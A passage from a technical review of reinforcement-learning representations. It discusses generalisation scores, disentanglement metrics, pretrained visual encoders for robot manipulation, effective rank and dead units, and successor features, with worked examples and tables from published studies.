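Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, had published the images that the encoders trained on, along with the generalisation score that Träuble and colleagues went on to test. Each image has labels for seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. To compute the score, a researcher trains one small network $g_k$ per factor to predict that factor's value $v_k$ from the frozen representation $\phi(x)$. The training images $D_1$ contain only some of the colours, and the test images $D_2$ contain others. The score is the negative of the average error,

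$$\text{GS}=-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\;\frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{x\in D_2}\frac{|g_k(\phi(x))-v_k(x)|}{c_k},$$

where $c_k$ puts the factors on a common scale and $K$ leaves out the factor that the shift changes, in this case colour.

Suppose the probe locates red and blue cubes to within a few millimetres but misplaces a cube of an unfamiliar colour by 6 cm. The encoder has then mapped the new cube to numbers that previously corresponded to a different position. A policy that uses the same numbers will probably send the finger to that position too. Ordinary probe accuracy would not reveal this problem because it is measured on images like the training images.

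The rank correlations below are for fully trained reaching policies without the extra penalty. "MLP" is the ordinary accuracy of a small neural network probe, and "GBT" is the accuracy of a probe that uses gradient-boosted decision trees. GS-OOD2-sim tests the probe on simulated images in new colours, and GS-OOD2-real tests it on photographs of the real robot.

| Measure | Reward in training | Reward in OOD1 | Reward in OOD2-sim |
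|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.48 | 0.43 | -0.03 |
| Reconstruction loss | -0.41 | -0.41 | 0.02 |
| MLP accuracy | 0.45 | 0.32 | -0.17 |
| GBT accuracy | 0.33 | 0.09 | -0.02 |
| GS-OOD2-sim | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| GS-OOD2-real | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

When the encoder's training images included the colours, the measures on familiar images are somewhat useful for predicting reward. (The reconstruction loss has a negative sign because a lower loss is better.) The ELBO needs no labels, yet it predicts OOD1 reward at least as well as the labelled probes do. When the colours are new to the encoder, all four measures fail, and so does training reward, which correlates with OOD1 reward but not with OOD2 reward. Training results are therefore almost no help in choosing an encoder that can handle unfamiliar colours.

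The generalisation scores showed the reverse pattern. GS-OOD2-sim had a correlation of 0.80 with reward under the same shift and practically none with reward in the other two settings. The matching score for OOD1 also correlated significantly with OOD1 reward, though less strongly. For policies trained with the extra penalty, that correlation disappeared after Träuble and colleagues adjusted for ordinary MLP accuracy. The correlations for the OOD2 scores remained after the same adjustment, and without the penalty the one for GS-OOD2-sim was still 0.59. The results for pushing were similar, although the measures on familiar images were generally weaker there.

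Most of the predictive power came from the cube's position and rotation, which makes sense because the policy receives the joint angles directly and does not need the colour. The score works so well because the probe and the policy are small networks of the same kind that must extract this same information from the same ten numbers, so the probe is close to being the policy without the reinforcement learning. Researchers use control tasks because a probe's accuracy may reflect its own learning, but this matters less when the policy can learn the same things. The results from the two ordinary probes support this reading, since the neural network predicted OOD1 reward better than the decision trees did, although both read the same facts from the same representations.

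The encoders trained on noisy images also did better under OOD2. Noise could only affect the frozen encoder, so this is good evidence that changing a representation changes robustness. But it doesn't show how much of the 0.80 comes from the difference between encoders trained with and without noise. If most of it does, the score would help less in choosing among encoders that all trained with noise.

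### On the real finger

Träuble and colleagues then ran 960 reaching policies, built on 96 encoders, on the real robot with a red cube. Red was a familiar colour, but real photographs differ greatly from the simulated images. Both OOD2 scores correlated significantly with performance, and the correlation was stronger for GS-OOD2-real, which uses real photographs. Reward on new colours in simulation was also a useful predictor. The reconstruction loss had a weaker correlation, which is still notable because it requires no labels and had failed as a predictor for new colours in simulation.

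For a harder test, they chose 50 policies with high GS-OOD2-real scores and gave them green and blue cubes. About 80 per cent brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Some pushing policies, also selected by score, moved a real cube to its target. These demonstrations show that policies trained only in simulation can work on a real robot without further training. They are weaker evidence for the score, because they included no low-scoring policies for comparison. The evidence for the score on the real robot therefore comes mainly from the red cube.

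### Does it help to separate the factors?

A representation is disentangled if each factor of the scene has its own coordinate. If colour affects only the third coordinate and the cube's position only the seventh and eighth, a policy that ignores the third will behave the same with a new colour.

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) made the best-known case for disentanglement in reinforcement learning. Its agent trains a disentangled encoder on unlabelled observations, learns a policy on top of this encoder, and then acts in a changed environment without further training. The paper reported a median improvement of 270.3 per cent over other agents. However, an encoder that separates the factors of variation well may also capture them more accurately, and accuracy alone could make the agent more robust.

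With 240 encoders, Träuble and colleagues could check this. They used four measures of disentanglement. One of them, the mutual information gap (MIG), finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor $v_k$ and compares them:

$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k)-I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of factors, $I$ is mutual information and $H(v_k)$ is the total uncertainty about factor $v_k$. The term for colour is 1 if one coordinate determines the colour and the others are unrelated to it. If two coordinates each determine the colour, the term is 0, although the representation contains just as much information. SAP similarly compares how well single coordinates predict a factor. DCI trains a predictor for each factor and tests whether each coordinate matters for only one factor. Modularity also examines each coordinate, but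 uses mutual information.

To adjust for accuracy, Träuble and colleagues predicted each encoder's success from the five encoders with the most similar MLP accuracy, then subtracted this prediction from the encoder's actual success. If disentanglement matters independently of accuracy, it should still correlate with the remainder.

| Measure | Correlation with OOD1 reward | After adjusting for MLP accuracy |
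|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| MIG | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| SAP | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Modularity | -0.30 | -0.28 |
| MLP accuracy itself | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The weak positive correlations nearly vanish after the adjustment. The remaining correlations for MIG and SAP are about as large as the one for MLP accuracy itself, so they probably reflect an imperfect adjustment. Modularity is an exception, because more modular encoders did somewhat worse and accuracy doesn't explain why. Under OOD2, none of the four measures had a meaningful positive correlation with reward.

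The results also give little evidence that disentanglement helps a policy learn faster. After 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps, DCI had a correlation of 0.31 with OOD1 reward, but this fell to -0.11 after the adjustment.

Disentanglement might not help an ordinary policy network. Rotating the ten-dimensional space would mix all the coordinates and ruin the disentanglement, but the network's first layer could undo the rotation by changing its weights. Training on only four colours also does little to make the policy ignore the colour coordinate. The extra penalty on the first layer was meant to encourage this by making the policy rely on fewer inputs. It improved performance under both OOD1 and OOD2 but somewhat reduced training reward, and the improvement had no clear link to disentanglement.

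OOD2 adds another difficulty, because the disentanglement measures describe how the encoder treats familiar images. An encoder that keeps eight familiar colours separate from position may still shift the position coordinates when given a ninth, and even a policy that ignores colour will then fail.

Other researchers have continued to defend disentanglement. In 2023 Dunion and colleagues proposed temporal disentanglement (TED), an auxiliary task in which the agent has to distinguish pairs of consecutive representations from non-consecutive pairs. The form of the classifier encourages each coordinate of the representation to follow one independent factor over time. *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Haket, 2025) reports that TED made agents more robust to unseen variations of their environments. Many earlier methods assume that the factors are independent,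 but *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for factors that are correlated in the training data.

Haket extended TED to factors that change within an episode, such as a background colour that drifts or suddenly switches, and reported better generalisation in several environments. In one group of Haket's tests, the agent keeps learning after the environment changes, so those tests measure how quickly it recovers, unlike the robot finger tests, which measured zero-shot performance.

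The two lines of work are compatible. Träuble and colleagues froze the encoder and compared many representations of similar accuracy. The TED studies trained the encoder and the policy together and compared agents with and without an auxiliary task. That task can help for reasons unrelated to the separation of factors. To show that separation itself matters, one would need to compare encoders that locate objects equally well under the shift but differ in how well they separate the factors.

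A different definition of a factor might also change the answer. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) defines factors as state variables that the agent can control independently. The cube's position would qualify, but its colour would not, because the finger cannot change it.

### Beyond autoencoders

Träuble and colleagues tested only VAEs with ten outputs, though they expected other kinds of encoder to behave similarly. Most current robot policies start from much larger encoders already trained on millions of images, and it is hard to say which colours or shapes count as new for these encoders.

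Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 such encoders on ten simulated tasks, including opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it by imitation learning, using ten expert demonstrations and no reward. They trained 60 policies per encoder, one for each combination of task, camera angle (two) and random seed (three). They then tested each policy, without further training, with new lighting, new textures and up to nine distracting objects.

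Encoders designed for robots did well in the training environment but often lost their advantage when the scene changed. The best of them ranked seventh of the 15 under these shifts, and the success rate of one fell from about 40 per cent to under 7 per cent. As with the finger, good performance in training did not reliably predict robustness.

Burns and colleagues found a better predictor for vision transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each one. The weights in the last layer form a map of the image. Burns and colleagues turned this map into an outline and compared it with an object's true outline, using a public collection of labelled photographs. Their score is the Jaccard index, the area where the two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the map selects 100 pixels, the object covers 80 and they share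 60, the index is $60/(100+80-60)=0.5$. None of these encoders was trained to outline objects, so a high score shows that an encoder learned to do this from other training.

The Jaccard index correlated strongly with success under the shifts, but accuracy at classifying photographs and shape bias (how much a network relies on shapes instead of textures) did not. The encoders with the highest index also kept the highest success rates as extra objects were added as distractors.

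The samples are small, however. Only ten of the 15 encoders are vision transformers. Shape bias looked promising for the older convolutional networks, but only three of them had the classifier needed to measure it. In the one test on a real robot, a policy that started from an encoder with a high index picked up a screwdriver in 4 of 10 attempts, while a policy that started from a robot-specific encoder never did. If the two policies were equally good, all four successes would still come from the same one about 9 per cent of the time.

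The robot-specific encoder failed by leading the gripper to the wrong place. With the other encoder, the robot usually found the screwdriver but then often failed to grip it. For the robot finger, too, the most useful part of the generalisation score concerned the object's position. Both studies may therefore have measured, in different ways, whether an encoder can still locate an object when the scene looks unfamiliar.

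### Newer robot policies

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict Burns and colleagues. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues trained linear probes on nine pretrained encoders to predict every property available from the simulator, including each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting and the robot's pose. They averaged the results into one score per encoder and compared it with the success of policies that had learned from 50 demonstrations per task. They did the same for segmentation. The figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line.

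| Simulated environment | Predicting the full state | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | -0.27 |
| RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.87 | -0.48 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the segmentation measure to Burns and colleagues and conclude that it doesn't carry over to other environments. But they changed the measure by training a new segmentation layer on images from the robot's simulator, whereas Burns and colleagues tested the unmodified attention map on ordinary photographs. An encoder may contain the information needed to outline objects even if its attention doesn't follow them. Dong and colleagues also included encoders that are not vision transformers, and they mostly measured success without a deliberate change in appearance. Their result is a good reason to doubt trained segmentation as a general measure,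 but it isn't a failed replication of the result from Burns and colleagues.

Their positive finding matches the first two columns of the robot finger's results, where ordinary probe accuracy predicted reward as long as the images were similar to the encoder's training data. RoboCasa comes closest to a test of generalisation, because its test kitchens differ markedly from those in training, and the correlation held there. However, large photograph collections presumably include many kitchens, so for encoders trained on them, RoboCasa may resemble OOD1 more than OOD2.

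The score can also mislead when an encoder is good at predicting things that matter little to the task. On the WidowX tasks, one encoder ranked first at predicting the position and shape of objects, which had little to do with success there, but ranked poorly on most of what did matter, so its average was misleadingly high. Different parts of the state mattered in different environments, and no subset was best in all of them.

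Dong and colleagues also tested five encoders on a real arm. Scores from the simulator had a correlation of 0.71 with real success, and scores based on estimated states from real images had a correlation of 0.53. With only five encoders, even a correlation of 0.71 would arise by chance nearly one time in five. They found better evidence by fine-tuning five encoders for state prediction and control together. All five led to better policies than when fine-tuned for control alone. For one encoder, the success rate rose from 68.3 to 74.0 per cent, or to 72.2 per cent when it was trained on state prediction first and control afterwards. These gains were in the training environment, so they show that state information is useful for control but not that it makes a policy robust.

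Several recent projects have measured robustness with LIBERO-Plus, which tests policies trained on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO after changing the camera, lighting, background, layout and instructions. *PAVE* (2026) compared three encoders by changing only the one the policy uses to see the current scene.

| Encoder | Success on LIBERO | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.5% | 82.0% |
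| LingBot-Vision | 97.8% | 83.1% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.9% | 87.0% |

The gap between the best and worst encoder grows from 1.4 percentage points on the original tasks to 5 on the altered ones. However, the best encoder has 56 per cent fewer failures than the worst on the original tasks and 28 per cent fewer on the altered ones, which suggests that the choice of encoder also matters without a shift. The encoders rank in the same order on both sets of tasks, so here the results in training would have identified the most robust one. But small differences in training are hard to measure when nearly every policy succeeds.

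Results in familiar and unfamiliar settings agree in *PAVE*, but they differ in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025). The latter presents a method for building robot policies from models that have already learned from images and text. The method aims to preserve what the models learned while they train on robot data. Two versions of a policy called OpenVLA did about equally well on familiar scenes, but the version with the full method was more robust when the visuals changed.

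Autoencoders may be a poor choice for this purpose. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trains a robot policy partly by having it predict how an encoder will represent a future image. Success on LIBERO-Plus was between 74.9 and 76.2 per cent with three encoders trained to recognise or describe images, but 60.0 per cent with a VAE. The comparison with the robot finger is indirect, because the encoder here supplies a training target and not the policy's input. Still, a VAE must use capacity to encode whatever fills the image, including backgrounds that the robot could ignore.

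*ActionPiece* (2026) reports a similar result for the representation of actions. It examines ways of turning a robot's movements into discrete symbols. Over 55 evaluations, success had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how accurately the symbols reproduce movements, and 0.68 with how well they preserve similarities between movements. The paper ranks methods only within each group of comparable experiments, to guard against differences between the groups. The correlations suggest that preserving these similarities can matter in addition to accuracy, at least for a policy's outputs.

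### Labels, and a shift known in advance

Proxy tasks are attractive because they need little computing. The 240 VAEs took about 0.62 years of computing on one graphics processor, while training and testing the finger's policies took 86.8 years of processor time. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computing as predicting the factors, and learning to push it took about ten times more than that. Dong and colleagues scored a small encoder in four minutes, whereas evaluating it with a full policy would have taken about 30 hours. Zhang and colleagues used their quick Atari probes to improve the encoders, and found that network size, the exact training objective and a component that predicts the next representation all made a difference.

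Those probes, like ordinary MLP accuracy, are measured only on familiar images. The robot finger's results give no reason to expect an encoder chosen this way to handle images unlike its training data. The same problem could affect the action probe in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), which freezes a policy's representation and tests whether a new network can predict the right actions from it. New episodes help check for memorising, but they test robustness only if they also look different from the training data.

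A generalisation score takes more preparation because it requires labels. A simulator can label images automatically, and Dittadi and colleagues generated a million that way, but they also needed more than 1,800 annotated photographs of the real robot. Researchers must also decide which facts to label. Cube position was an obvious choice for a finger that reaches for a cube, but a household robot with hundreds of tasks would need a long list, and the WidowX case showed that irrelevant items can distort the average.

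Second, the researcher has to know roughly, though not exactly, what will change. A score from real photographs had a correlation of 0.63 with reward on new colours in simulation, and a score from new colours in simulation helped to predict performance on the real robot. But neither OOD2 score predicted performance on OOD1, so a test under one kind of change can be useless for another. The experiments don't show how well a score based on new colours would predict performance if the camera moved.

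A researcher who already has images of the new environment could also add them to the encoder's training data, since a VAE needs no labels. The change would then be new only to the policy, as in OOD1, where the ELBO is a reasonable guide. The score is most useful when retraining is impractical, for instance because the encoder is too large or there are only enough new images for a test.

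## Effective rank and why its link with performance breaks

Unlike a generalisation score, effective rank requires neither labels nor examples of the expected change, so a researcher can compute it from any batch of observations at any point in training. It became prominent in reinforcement learning through *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), which found that effective rank often falls as an agent trains and that the return tends to fall with it.

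Write the representations of a batch of states as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, with one column for each of the $d$ features. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d\ge0$ describe how far the batch extends along $d$ perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for all but a share $\delta$ of the total:

$$\text{srank}_\delta(\Phi)=\min\left\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i}\ge 1-\delta\right\}.$$

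Kumar and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01, so the effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99 per cent of the total. Suppose the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, which add up to 16.1. The largest makes up 62.1 per cent of the total, the largest two 93.2 per cent and the largest three 99.4 per cent, so the effective rank is 3. The ordinary rank is 4 because all four singular values are non-zero.

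Researchers usually measure effective rank in the last layer before the output. DQN's action values are weighted sums of this layer's features, so if the features vary along only a few directions, the output layer can produce only a few independent patterns of values. States that differ only along a missing direction get the same action values.

A low rank can still be appropriate. On the 3 by 3 grid, a representation with one feature per cell has an effective rank of 9. One with a feature per column has a rank of 3, but the agent only needs to know its column. A representation with one feature per row also has a rank of 3, but it would be useless for this task. Effective rank depends on how many distinctions a representation makes, regardless of whether the agent needs them.

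### Training on the network's own estimates

Kumar and colleagues attribute the falling rank to the combination of gradient descent and bootstrapping. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, tends to find simple solutions. In their analysis of networks without non-linear activations, large singular values grow much faster than small ones. This tendency often helps a network generalise in supervised learning, where the labels are fixed. But DQN's targets come partly from an older copy of the network, which is called bootstrapping. Any detail the older copy lost is also missing from its part of the targets, and the next round of training removes more.

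One of their models writes a round of training as

$$Q_{k+1}=A\,(R+\gamma P Q_k),$$

where $Q_k$ holds the current value estimates, $R$ the rewards, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards and $P$ the probabilities of moving between states. The matrix $A$ represents the simplification that training introduces. Suppose that the targets merely repeat the last estimates, and that $A$ preserves 90 per cent of one component and 50 per cent of another. After five rounds, 59 per cent of the first component remains but only 3 per cent of the second. Real rewards restore some detail, so the rank can rise between two rounds. Kumar and colleagues proved for simplified models that it nevertheless tends to fall, particularly once the targets are close to the current estimates.

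The Atari experiments mainly used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded play. DQN had 512 features, but its effective rank often ended between 20 and 100, and its return generally deteriorated as the rank fell. Four times as much data did not prevent the rank from collapsing. When agents collected their own data, more updates per step of play led to an earlier collapse and lower returns.

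Two control experiments support the explanation. In a gridworld, the rank still collapsed when the researchers restarted the network from random weights in every round, so a gradual build-up of damage in the weights cannot be the whole cause. The rank did not collapse when the network learned from the returns that followed each state instead of from its own estimates.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by adding the penalty $\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2$, which pushes the largest and smallest singular values together. It improved offline DQN on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent. For agents that collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6 per cent but lowered DQN's by 11.5 per cent. The penalty also limits the overall size of the features, which effective rank does not measure, so even the gains do not show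 the effect of rank alone.

### A narrow sweep and a broad one

Kumar and colleagues did not claim that a higher rank causes a higher return, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion from these results. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on three collections of recorded data.

| Collection | Tasks | Main type of agent |
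|---|---|---|
| bsuite | Small test problems, such as balancing a pole | DQN with a small network |
| Atari | Arcade games shown as images | DQN with convolutional layers |
| DeepMind Lab | A 3D level with apples and lemons, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings | A value-learning agent with memory |

The narrow sweep on Atari covered only offline DQN, with batches of 32 transitions and a few learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.) Agents with a higher effective rank at the end of training earned higher returns. The broad sweep added other models and a much wider range of settings, and the positive relation disappeared and almost reversed. Some low-rank agents matched the best returns of the narrow sweep, and some high-rank agents did badly. On DeepMind Lab, effective rank didn't correlate strongly with returns either, whether the types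 of agent were pooled or examined separately.

Pooling different groups can hide a relation that holds within every group, so Gulcehre and colleagues checked for this with 256 configurations on two Atari games, Asterix and Gravitar. Rank and return were strongly correlated among networks with ReLU activations. Those with above-median rank scored 0.09 points higher on Asterix and 1.15 points higher on Gravitar, on a normalised scale. The correlation disappeared among networks with tanh, a smooth activation that keeps outputs between -1 and 1. So the original finding holds for ReLU networks trained in a particular way, but researchers cannot rely on it to compare different kinds of network.

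### Three phases of learning

The same rank can also mean different things at different points in training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of an offline DQN agent with ReLU activations.

| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drops to a very low value within a few updates, then begins to rise | Simple, with low returns |
| 2 | Rises, then usually levels off | More complex, with high returns |
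| 3 | Collapses again, often to 1 | Returns often collapse too |

An agent with a low rank may therefore have barely begun to learn, or it may have broken down. Across 12 learning rates, rank was low at the lowest rates, where agents were still in the first phase, and at the highest, where they had already reached the third. On Ice Hockey, where most of the recorded play was close to random, the agent never left the first phase. Many agents never reached the third phase, which required long training and appeared only in offline agents that bootstrap.

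Effective rank is hard to use for choosing an agent without running it in the environment. After two million updates, choosing the learning rate with the highest effective rank gave an average regret (the chosen agent's shortfall from the best one) of 0.24. Choosing the learning rate with the fewest dead units (ReLU units that never respond) gave 0.45. After 20 million updates, average regret was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units. A researcher would have to know in advance which measure suited the length of training.

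### Dead units and the causal diagram

Dead units help explain why the correlation depends on ReLU. A unit that always outputs zero adds no direction to the representation, so if 450 of 512 units are dead, the effective rank is at most 62. High learning rates produce more dead units, and Gulcehre and colleagues believe these units cause both the low rank and the poor returns of the third phase. Networks with tanh do not lose units in this way.

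The paper's causal diagram shows how a third factor can produce a correlation between effective rank $\beta$ and performance $\lambda$. The researcher's method of choosing a model, $M$, determines the known settings $h$, such as the task, architecture, learning rate and length of training. Hidden factors $A$, including dead units and the size of the weights, change as the agent learns. Both $h$ and $A$ can affect $\beta$ and $\lambda$, so either can be the third factor. The narrow sweep fixed most of $h$ and varied the learning rate. A rate that was too high could kill units, lowering both rank and return. In the broad sweep, other settings changed the rank without changing the return in the same direction.

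Nobody can set the rank directly, because it is a result of training. Gulcehre and colleagues instead changed other things that affect it.

| Change | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| tanh in place of ReLU | Higher, by 67 on average in one set of Atari runs | No consistent improvement |
| A heavily weighted auxiliary task, CURL, which matches an image with an altered copy of itself | No collapse | Worse |
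| Imitating the recorded actions instead of using DQN | Higher | Lower |
| The RMSProp optimiser in place of Adam | Usually higher | Lower |

In another test, a copy of a partly trained agent kept learning from the frozen original's play. When the copy learned from observed returns, its effective rank rose but its performance still dropped.

These results show that a high rank is not enough for good performance. They are weaker evidence that rank has no effect, since each change also altered things other than rank. For example, a heavily weighted auxiliary task can interfere with learning from the reward and cancel any benefit of a higher rank. Gulcehre and colleagues found poor performance when the rank was extremely low, so severe collapse still matters. A representation with a single direction can support only a very simple value function.

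### Return, continued learning and new environments

"Performance" in this research can mean the return on the training task, plasticity (the ability to keep learning), or generalisation to a new environment, and rank need not predict all three. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), networks trained on a series of tasks lost plasticity as their effective rank fell, but they also developed larger weights and more dead units. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that it is still unclear whether inactive units cause the loss or merely accompany it.

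Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this ability directly. They trained saved copies of Atari agents, taken from different points in training, to reproduce the outputs of a random network, with 50,000 updates for each copy. On average, later copies were modestly worse at this in most games. They also measured "feature rank", which counts the singular values above a fixed cutoff after adjusting for the number of states. If every feature shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the effective rank stays the same, but the feature rank can drop to zero.

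The two tests sometimes gave different results. In games with frequent rewards, agents became worse at fitting new targets, but their feature rank did not consistently fall. In difficult games, higher feature rank was associated with higher scores, and one agent learned a version of Pong only after its rank had recovered from a collapse. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently high rank seems necessary for progress but does not guarantee it. This is compatible with Gulcehre and colleagues' finding that some low-rank agents succeed, provided that a sufficiently high rank can still be a small number.

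Only a few experiments tested agents on anything new. Gulcehre and colleagues argue that even ordinary tests of offline agents require some generalisation, because the agents meet situations missing from their recorded data. The agents are still playing the game they trained on, though. They came closer to testing a new environment when they shifted or rescaled the images in six Atari games at test time. They divided each agent's score on altered images by its normal score, then summarised the results across levels of distortion. DQN scored 2.04 for shifts and 1.60 for rescaling, while agents that imitated recorded actions scored 1.26 and 0.87. DQN had the lower effective rank, so greater robustness does not require a higher one. But a comparison of only two training methods cannot show that a low rank helps.

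*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) examined whether low rank explained why some representations failed when the reward changed. In every environment except a maze, most methods' representations had nearly full rank, so low rank could explain few of the failures in those environments. The paper also points out that a network could maintain full rank by enlarging irrelevant features.

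The most direct evidence on unseen levels concerns dead units. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents for ten rounds in a gridworld and in CoinRun, a Procgen game. Between rounds they shuffled the pixels, replaced the levels or added new ones, and they tested the agents on both training and held-out levels. In the gridworld, larger weights and more dead units were associated with greater declines in performance on both sets of levels. When they combined five measures in one statistical model, only the number of dead units still predicted performance on the held-out levels.

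Their results also show that restoring plasticity does not always improve generalisation. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, restored the agents' ability to learn the training levels. With shuffled pixels, however, agents with layer normalisation performed worse on held-out levels than agents with no remedy.

| Study | Internal measure | Return on the training task | Ability to keep learning | New environments |
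|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Effective rank | Yes | Partly, as the error in fitting later targets | No |
| Lyle and colleagues | Feature rank | Yes | Yes, with random targets | No |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Effective rank | Yes | Not directly | Altered images only |
| Juliani and Ash | Dead units and weight size, among others | Yes | Yes, over ten rounds | Held-out levels |

### Equal spread and small bottlenecks

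Recent research has moved from counting directions to controlling how the representation uses them. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, argue that features should be isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. (This differs from orthogonality in the maze experiments, which concerned the angles between pairs of representations.)

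Their argument treats the output layer as following a moving target. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the features along one direction, $e$ the error of the output weights in that direction, and $u$ the speed at which the target drifts. If the variances stay constant, the error follows

$$\dot e=-2\lambda e-\frac{u}{\lambda}.$$

A small variance slows error correction and amplifies the drift. With steady drift, the error in a direction with variance $\lambda$ settles at $u/(2\lambda^2)$. If two directions share a total variance of 2 equally, each has an error of $0.5u$. If their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the errors are about $0.14u$ and $50u$. The effective rank is 2 in both cases, so it would not reflect the hundredfold difference in the larger error.

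Saheb Pasand and colleagues added a penalty called SIGReg to encourage an equal spread. It projects the representations onto random directions and compares each projection with a normal distribution. They tested it with PQN, a Q-learning method that runs many copies of a game in parallel. The penalty raised the rank, reduced the number of inactive units and improved learning on 51 of 57 Atari games. The median improvement in the area under the learning curve was 138 per cent. Gains for PPO were smaller.

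SIGReg changes more than the rank, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Gulcehre and colleagues. A penalty that equalised the variances without requiring a normal distribution helped less, so the shape of the distribution appears to matter too. The Atari scores come from the games the agents trained on. In an image-classification test, networks with SIGReg recovered faster each time the researchers shuffled the labels, which is evidence about their ability to keep learning. Neither test measured generalisation to a new environment.

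In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) restricted the rank instead. They placed a fixed projection after the encoder that passed only $k$ numbers to the rest of the agent, so the rank of its output could not exceed $k$. Two numbers were enough to match the ordinary agent on simple control tasks, and one to three on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Full Atari games and simulated robots needed more, but far fewer than the 512 or 256 features the encoders produced. On a simulated humanoid with $k$ fixed at 8, changing the encoder's width made little difference.

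Todorov and Sabatelli's ordinary agents also learned well with a comparatively low effective rank. But when learning collapsed, the rank usually dropped sharply. On the Atari game Phoenix, for example, both rank and return collapsed when the agent trained a large projection instead of keeping it fixed. A sudden drop may therefore be a more useful warning than a low value, since tasks differ in how many directions they need. Todorov and Sabatelli measured returns only on the training tasks, including one set of ten robot tasks learned together, so they did not test whether a small bottleneck helps or harms generalisation.

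In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) propose a different measure, causal emergence, which estimates how much a whole representation predicts about its own future beyond what its parts predict separately. Measured early in training, it predicted final reward in six environments better than any single standard measure they tried, though usually not better than all of them combined. They left generalisation to new environments for future work.

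## Representations built to serve new rewards

Researchers compute effective rank without considering how the next task will differ from the last, so no theory predicts when a particular rank will help. There is a theory for tasks that differ only in their reward, as when the reward moved on the 3 by 3 grid. In that case, an agent can learn in advance where its behaviour leads and work out later what each place is worth.

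### Separating where the agent goes from what it earns

A policy moves through a chain of three states, from A to B to C, and then the episode ends. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. An agent that starts in A visits A immediately, B after one step and C after two, so its discounted visits are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
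| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The value of a starting state is the sum of the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the reward for its column. If the only reward is 1, at C, then A is worth 0.81. If the rewards change to 2 at B and −1 at C, A is worth $0.9\times2-0.81=0.99$, which the agent can calculate without acting in the environment again.

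A table with a column for every state is impractical for anything as large as an Atari game. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe each state by a short list of features $\phi(s)$ and add up the features the agent will meet. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are

$$\psi^\pi(s)=E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(S_t)\;\Big|\;S_0=s,\pi\Big].$$

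If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\phi(s)^\top w$, the weights factor out of the discounted sum of future rewards, so the policy's value is the dot product $\psi^\pi(s)^\top w$.

Suppose the first feature marks food and the second marks water. A has only food, $(1,0)$, B has only water, $(0,1)$, and C has both, $(1,1)$. The successor features of A are then

$$(1,0)+0.9\,(0,1)+0.81\,(1,1)=(1.81,\,1.71).$$

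For an agent that gains 2 from food and loses 1 from water, $w=(2,-1)$ and A is worth $2\times1.81-1.71=1.91$. Adding up the rewards along the path gives the same answer, $2-0.9+0.81=1.91$. If the agent becomes thirsty, only $w$ changes.

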